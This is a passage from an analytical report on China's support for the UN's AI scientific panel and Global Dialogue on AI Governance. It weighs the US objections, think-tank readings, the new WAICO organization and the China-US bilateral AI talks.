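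The session does not seem to have produced an agreement between governments. The resolution provided only for a Co-Chairs' summary in 2026. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (Zhang, 2026), a Xinhua article on the close of the meeting, describes participants calling for flexible governance, technological cooperation and protection of human rights, and notes that the Panel presented its report. The article mentions no declaration or new commitments from states.

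### Help offered outside the two bodies

Both bodies depend partly on voluntary contributions. At the June meeting, Bengio asked governments to keep funding in-person meetings. One in Madrid in April, which Spain had offered to host, had helped the Panel agree on the structure of its report. In the published texts and summaries of their speeches, Chinese officials do not promise money or staff to either body, though China may have helped without announcing it.

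China has been more active in providing its own training. In May 2026 its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, reported that the Group of Friends had held four open meetings in about two years and organized three workshops in China for nearly 200 representatives of member states. Another workshop, co-hosted with the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, was due to be held in Zhejiang at the end of that month. In *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2026), Fu also said that the Group should advance the Panel and the Dialogue so that AI does not become a "game of the rich countries".

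This help is practical but modest in scale, and the numbers do not cover what the participants learned or whether their governments changed anything afterwards. It also gives China more control than a contribution to the Panel would, because China co-chairs the group and the workshops take place in China.

China has also used other settings in Geneva. In November 2025 it organized an event on "solidarity for AI governance" with Pakistan and Zambia. Valovaya, the head of the UN's Geneva office, opened the event (*Director-General's remarks at the Opening of the “Geneva Dialogue*, 2025). In July 2026 a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai helped found a UN-promoted network for AI capacity-building. Representatives of 19 countries and organizations signed its cooperation framework, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026).

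China's largest offer came outside the UN, ten days after the Geneva Dialogue ended. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training opportunities over five years (China Daily, *Xi calls for equitable AI governance*, 2026). That averages 1,000 a year, compared with the nearly 200 people who had attended the Group of Friends' workshops since it began. This suggests that China has plenty of capacity to help and prefers to do so mainly through programmes it runs itself.

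### China's position since July

China raised digital sovereignty again at a UN meeting on information technology and international security, held in New York from 20 to 24 July. It submitted a position paper that made respect for digital sovereignty a separate principle, alongside the older idea of "cyber sovereignty". According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), this was a new step in carrying out Xi's Global Governance Initiative. The meeting belongs to a separate UN process on security, so the paper is not a proposal to the Panel or the Dialogue, but it shows that Jia's use of the term was more than a passing remark.

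In September, China and the United States set up a bilateral dialogue on AI, and a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether this was a change in China's approach. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China still wanted the UN to be the main channel and was also willing to talk to the United States directly, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since countries often negotiate in several places at once, but the bilateral talks give China another way to deal with the United States, which objects to the Panel and the Global Dialogue.

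The Dialogue will next meet in New York in May 2027, when the Panel is due to present its first full annual report. States will have to be more specific in the planned consultations on "common understandings" than they were in Geneva. China does not appear to have published a position on that session or on whether the common understandings should cover the risks the Panel described.

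## What China's support amounts to: the competing readings

Chinese officials, the US government and outside analysts disagree about why China supports the two bodies and what it gains, though they mostly agree on what it has done there.

### China's case for the UN as main channel

China's argument is about who takes part in governing AI. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, made it at a meeting in Xi'an on 21 August 2026. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun (2026) called the UN the "most universal, representative and authoritative" international organization and warned against letting a few countries or companies monopolize AI resources. He wanted rules that all countries accept, with developing countries taking an equal part in making them. He described the Panel and the Dialogue as "important platforms" for building consensus.

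The best argument for this position is that the alternatives leave out most of the world. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries, agreed on AI principles in 2019 that the G20 then drew on. Most developing countries belong to neither group. Many governments besides China's find this argument persuasive. *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, says that many of the countries behind the Dialogue value it for the UN's legitimacy.

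The phrase "main channel" appears in two documents from China's annual World AI Conference, the Shanghai Declaration of 2024 and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025. Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji of Fudan University explain it most fully in *以联合国为“主渠道”的全球人工智能治理进程* (2026). They say the UN's job is to connect separate institutions, bring their norms into line and provide common safeguards, with the active cooperation of others, and that the phrase does not give the UN exclusive control. This role gives the UN less authority than a regulator has, but more than technical coordination would.

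The researchers formulated this definition themselves, drawing on China's diplomatic statements. It makes the doctrine easier to defend but harder to test, because China can do almost anything outside the UN and still call the UN the main channel.

Jiang and Jiang also openly acknowledge the UN's weaknesses. In a 2025 count, 53 UN entities reported 729 AI projects. The researchers say that responsibilities overlap, information flows poorly and parts of the system may compete. Most of the UN's AI texts are non-binding guidelines. The UN has no clear policy on how existing treaties, such as those on biological weapons and racial discrimination, apply to AI. Because decisions need consensus, members avoid sensitive subjects. The researchers cite the exclusion of military AI from the Panel and the Dialogue as an example. They still think the UN is irreplaceable for reaching minimum agreement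 and keeping developing countries involved.

### The American case against the two bodies

On 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Laura Caroli and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington report in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* (2025) that he also called existential risk an "ideological fixation".

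In the second speech, given before the February 2026 vote on the Panel's members, the US delegate called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations. She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

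The argument for this is reasonable. The UN is short of money and already has hundreds of AI projects, so two more bodies may add meetings without adding much knowledge. A forum open to every government also gives authoritarian ones a say in norms on surveillance and speech. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that international AI governance efforts often favour "burdensome regulations" and are open to growing influence from the Chinese Communist Party.

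The US accusation of overreach does not fit the resolution very well. The Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, and the Dialogue cannot regulate anyone. One of the Dialogue's seven topics is human rights, which the US delegate named as a core mission of the UN. The American argument is stronger as a warning about what the two bodies could become. Chinese officials have given some grounds for that warning by repeatedly calling for common standards and rules, which neither body can now produce.

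The United States also has its own strategy for setting global standards, which CSIS describes as exporting American AI so widely that other countries adopt American standards along with it. Washington therefore objects partly to the venue, because it expects to do better in the market than in a UN forum of 193 states.

### The case that China gains where the US steps back

Caroli and Mande argue that the Chinese Communist Party sees UN governance as a way to weaken US leadership in AI and build soft power. At the same Security Council meeting, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu criticized "high fences around a small yard", a reference to US export controls. He wanted countries to set norms and standards by consensus, which would reduce American influence. CSIS adds that the US withdrawal leaves a "leadership vacuum" that China appears ready to fill.

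*Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), from the British think tank Chatham House, describes similar concerns. It says that China worked with the Group of 77 in the Global Digital Compact talks to promote state-centred governance, strict sovereignty and non-interference. The Group's 2025 demands for a plenary of governments and a separate track for states fit this pattern.

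The timing supports this reading only in part. China has had more room since the United States stayed away from the Dialogue's launch and voted against the Panel's members. But China was already calling for AI governance within the UN framework in 2023, when the United States was still active in international AI diplomacy. CSIS itself finds China's position broadly consistent over time. The US retreat made China's support more rewarding, but it cannot be why China first took the position.

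It is also unclear how much influence there is to gain. The Group of 77 lost most of its proposals for state control, so China's weight in the Group did not give it control over the text. Chatham House calls the new bodies "mostly powerless". Caroli and Mande think the American rejection makes the Dialogue less relevant in the near term, so even if China is taking the lead there, it may gain less influence from doing so.

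Chatham House, however, points out that norms can be powerful without being binding. *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026), by the African policy research institute Research ICT Africa, likewise says the Dialogue has "global agenda-setting power". The Dialogue could then be worth leading even if it produces only discussion.

China may sincerely think the UN is the fairest venue and also expect to benefit from it. Speeches cannot show how much each motive matters. Better evidence is what China does when it has alternatives to the UN, and what it has given up to support the two bodies.

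### WAICO: partner or rival

China's most important alternative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, ten days after the Dialogue opened in Geneva. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

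Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed the WAICO agreement at the end of July, according to the state broadcaster CCTV (2026). The *Beijing Daily* (2026) reported that China's legislature approved it on 6 November, making China the first country to ratify it. By then WAICO had 38 founding members, the Foreign Ministry told Xinhua. That is about a fifth of the UN's membership, and most of the 134 members of the Group of 77 have not joined.

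China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), in its account of the signing, says the agreement makes WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and "global governance" on AI. According to Xinhua, WAICO will prioritize capacity-building through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It will also match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, encourage open-source development, and support the UN's role and the Global Digital Compact.

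There is a good case that WAICO complements the UN bodies. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has a budget for training people or building infrastructure, and WAICO could do that work. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the World AI Conference the next day. He called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He probably would not have done so if he saw WAICO as a serious threat to the UN, although a Secretary-General also has reasons to be polite to a major member state.

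The case that WAICO rivals the UN process starts with their overlapping subject matter. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open source. The Dialogue's topics include capacity-building, open source and the compatibility of governance approaches. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said at the conference that WAICO could become a leading institution shaping the future of global AI, which is close to the role China says it wants for the UN.

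WAICO also differs from the institution China had in mind in its 2023 Initiative, which was to be within the UN framework. China has now founded WAICO with governance in its mandate, but it is independent of the UN.

The Fudan researchers Jiang and Jiang warn that AI initiatives outside the UN, such as those of the EU, the OECD and the G7, compete with the UN for countries' attention. They also say that the UN depends on its members for staff, money and technology. They don't mention WAICO, which China had proposed before they submitted their article in September 2025, but the same concern applies to it. Although WAICO is open to more countries than the G7 is, a small foreign ministry still has to choose which meetings its AI expert attends.

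A reporter from The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, asked the Foreign Ministry how WAICO relates to the UN's platform for AI governance. Spokesperson Lin Jian answered that China was "committed to advancing global AI governance under the UN framework" and cited its 2024 resolution and its support for the Global Digital Compact. In the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026), he does not say how WAICO and the UN would divide their work, or whether WAICO would report to the UN or use the Panel's findings. Xinhua says only that WAICO's members will explore cooperation with the UN.

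So far the evidence fits the analysts' reading better than China's. China hosts WAICO, chose its main purpose and moved quickly to ratify the agreement, but has announced no money or staff for the Panel or the Dialogue. That suggests China values influence over an institution more than the institution's UN affiliation. The evidence does not show that China wants to weaken the UN bodies, which it continues to praise and attend.

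WAICO's voting rules and budget would reveal a lot about how far China controls it, but the official summaries describe neither. The Dialogue's May 2027 session should also provide evidence. If WAICO's members arrive with a shared position on standards, they could make agreement at the UN easier or present everyone else with a finished text.

WAICO is awkward for the American position too. It supports Washington's suspicion that China wants to shape international AI rules, but American opposition to the UN bodies has not stopped China from building its own organization, in which the United States has no seat.

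### The China-US AI Dialogue

The bilateral talks that China and the United States set up in September 2026 raise a different problem, because they include only two countries, while China's case for the UN is that every country should take part in decisions about AI.

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun reaffirmed the main-channel position that month in reply to a reporter who had also asked whether the arrangement was closer to the American model and could be an adequate framework for global AI governance. According to Global Times, Guo called the bilateral talks an "important pathway" for developing AI for good and part of a stable relationship between the two countries. In the published reply, he does not say whether the talks would be adequate.

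Under Jiang and Jiang's definition there is no contradiction, since a main channel allows for others. China and the United States also have a strong practical reason to talk, because they have most of the world's advanced computing power and safety rules that either of them ignores will have limited effect. They can also discuss military AI, which the Panel and the Dialogue cannot. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, which is more specific than anything governments have agreed at the Dialogue. Their agreement is included in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI.

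The risk for China's position is that the division of labour becomes permanent. If China and the United States settle the hardest safety questions between themselves, the UN could become the main channel for capacity-building and little else. Developing countries would then take part in discussions about training programmes but be left out of those about the most dangerous systems.

Guo's answer favours China's reading, but it only restates policy. The bilateral talks give some support to the American view that governments can deal with AI without a UN body. They also show that Washington objects to the UN's role, not to discussing AI with China. It would help to know the agenda and whether China plans to bring any results to the UN. If it did, the talks could strengthen the UN as the main channel.

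### What support costs China

China has given up very little by supporting the two bodies, because they cannot bind it, inspect its companies or examine its military use of AI. It does discuss autonomous weapons elsewhere at the UN. Chatham House notes that excluding military AI also leaves it unclear how the bodies will treat technology with both civilian and military uses.

A country's support for a body that cannot bind it is weak evidence of commitment. European governments back such bodies too, and CSIS thinks Western states are partly protecting their reputations. The lack of binding power also makes American opposition harder to explain, since the bodies cannot constrain the United States either.

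China runs some reputational risk. It speaks alongside developing countries, but Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), written after the Geneva meeting, groups it with the United States as an AI superpower. The Dialogue's topics also include human rights, transparency and human oversight, areas where other governments could criticize China. None of this has yet required China to change a policy.

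Chinese leaders say they want stronger measures. MIRI quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who in January 2025 called for countries to discuss "robust rules" for AI within the UN framework, and Xi, who in July 2026 warned about loss of control and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. These statements go well beyond capacity-building and count against the idea that China supports the UN bodies only because they are weak.

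However, China has not turned these ideas into proposals in its public statements at the two bodies. It could, for example, offer to share safety test results for Chinese models with the Panel, or suggest that countries report serious AI incidents to one another. WAICO has not made up for the lack of such proposals so far. Xinhua reassures prospective members that joining will not bring "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. This is a sensible way to recruit countries worried about falling behind, but it also leaves Chinese developers free to continue as they are.

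Open-source AI could test China's support for the Panel. China promotes it at the UN as a way to share the technology, and Jiang and Jiang count it among China's main contributions to AI governance. Once a developer has released a powerful model for anyone to download, it cannot reliably take the model back or stop people from removing its safeguards. If the Panel concluded that some models were too dangerous to release this way, China would have to choose between keeping a policy that brings it influence and accepting the findings of a body it says it supports.
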